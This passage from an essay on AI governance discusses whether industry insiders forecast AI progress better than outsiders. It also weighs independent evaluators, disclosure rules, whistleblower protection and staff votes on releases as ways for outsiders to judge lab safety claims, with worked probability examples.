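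No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of frontier lab staff with that of outsiders, but two surveys compare their predictions. Karger and colleagues recruited 27 people from companies that develop or apply frontier models, and found that differences between their five groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between industry professionals and other experts, although the median expert expected less progress than lab leaders did. Groups that make the same forecasts will be equally accurate, so these results suggest that any advantage industry staff have on such questions is small. But "industry" is a broad category, and staff with access to the newest models might still do better. LEAP's questions about 2026 are about to resolve, and the institute could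 then publish its panelists' accuracy by employer.

Even if insiders clearly did better on such questions, that wouldn't settle whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about energy or weapons, are a limited test, but the result suggests that an insider could be excellent at predicting next year's models and no better than anyone else at predicting extinction.

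### Access instead of trust

Outsiders don't have to rely as much on insiders' judgments if someone independent can see what the insiders see. Marcus has long called for scientific panels to review AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, a weaker version of this kind of review.

How much a clean report from an evaluator should reassure an outsider depends on how likely the evaluator would be to find and publish a serious flaw. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has such a flaw. If the evaluator would find and publish 80% of serious flaws, a clean report lowers her estimate to 4.8%. If it would publish only 40%, because it misses some and keeps quiet about others, the same report lowers her estimate to 13%.

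Evaluators who work inside a lab would face several of the same pressures as its staff. They wouldn't own its shares, but they would spend time with its engineers, and some would hope to work there. Their access would also depend on the company's goodwill, as Labenz's did at OpenAI, and the company might control what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. Being paid by the company can also affect their judgments, as the experiment with working auditors suggested, and Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture to evaluate it.

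To reduce these pressures, a regulator or a common fund could choose and pay the evaluators, and a contract could let them publish without the lab's approval and keep their access after a critical report. Evaluators could also rotate between labs, because someone who spends five years at one lab will gradually pick up the staff's assumptions. As she comes to make the same errors they do, her agreement with them becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

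Disclosure rules let outsiders judge evidence for themselves. At present, labs mostly choose which results to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab that reports no problems actually found none. Labs have sometimes been more open than people expected. Epoch AI found that some of its forecasters had predicted low scores on the hacking benchmark because they thought labs would avoid reporting high ones, but the labs reported them anyway. Requiring labs to announce each safety test before running it, then publish the result, would prevent them from reporting only the tests that went well. Such a rule would be harder to apply to results that could help an attacker or a competitor, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence.

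Protecting whistleblowers makes insiders' silence more informative. Suppose the ordinary engineer in the earlier example fears losing her job, and speaks out only 20% of the time after a bad result and 4% of the time after a good one. Her silence lowers an outsider's estimate only from 5% to 4.7%. If good protection raises these rates to 80% and 16%, her silence lowers the estimate to 3.3%, while an alarm still raises it to 9%. But people who risk nothing by speaking may do so on weaker grounds, and outsiders would then be right to give each alarm less weight.

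Marcus also wants companies to release models only if their staff agree that the models are safe. This would let worried employees block a release, and outsiders could infer from a release that none of them had objected. But a lone objector would delay her colleagues' product and perhaps lower the value of their shares, so staff would need to vote in secret.
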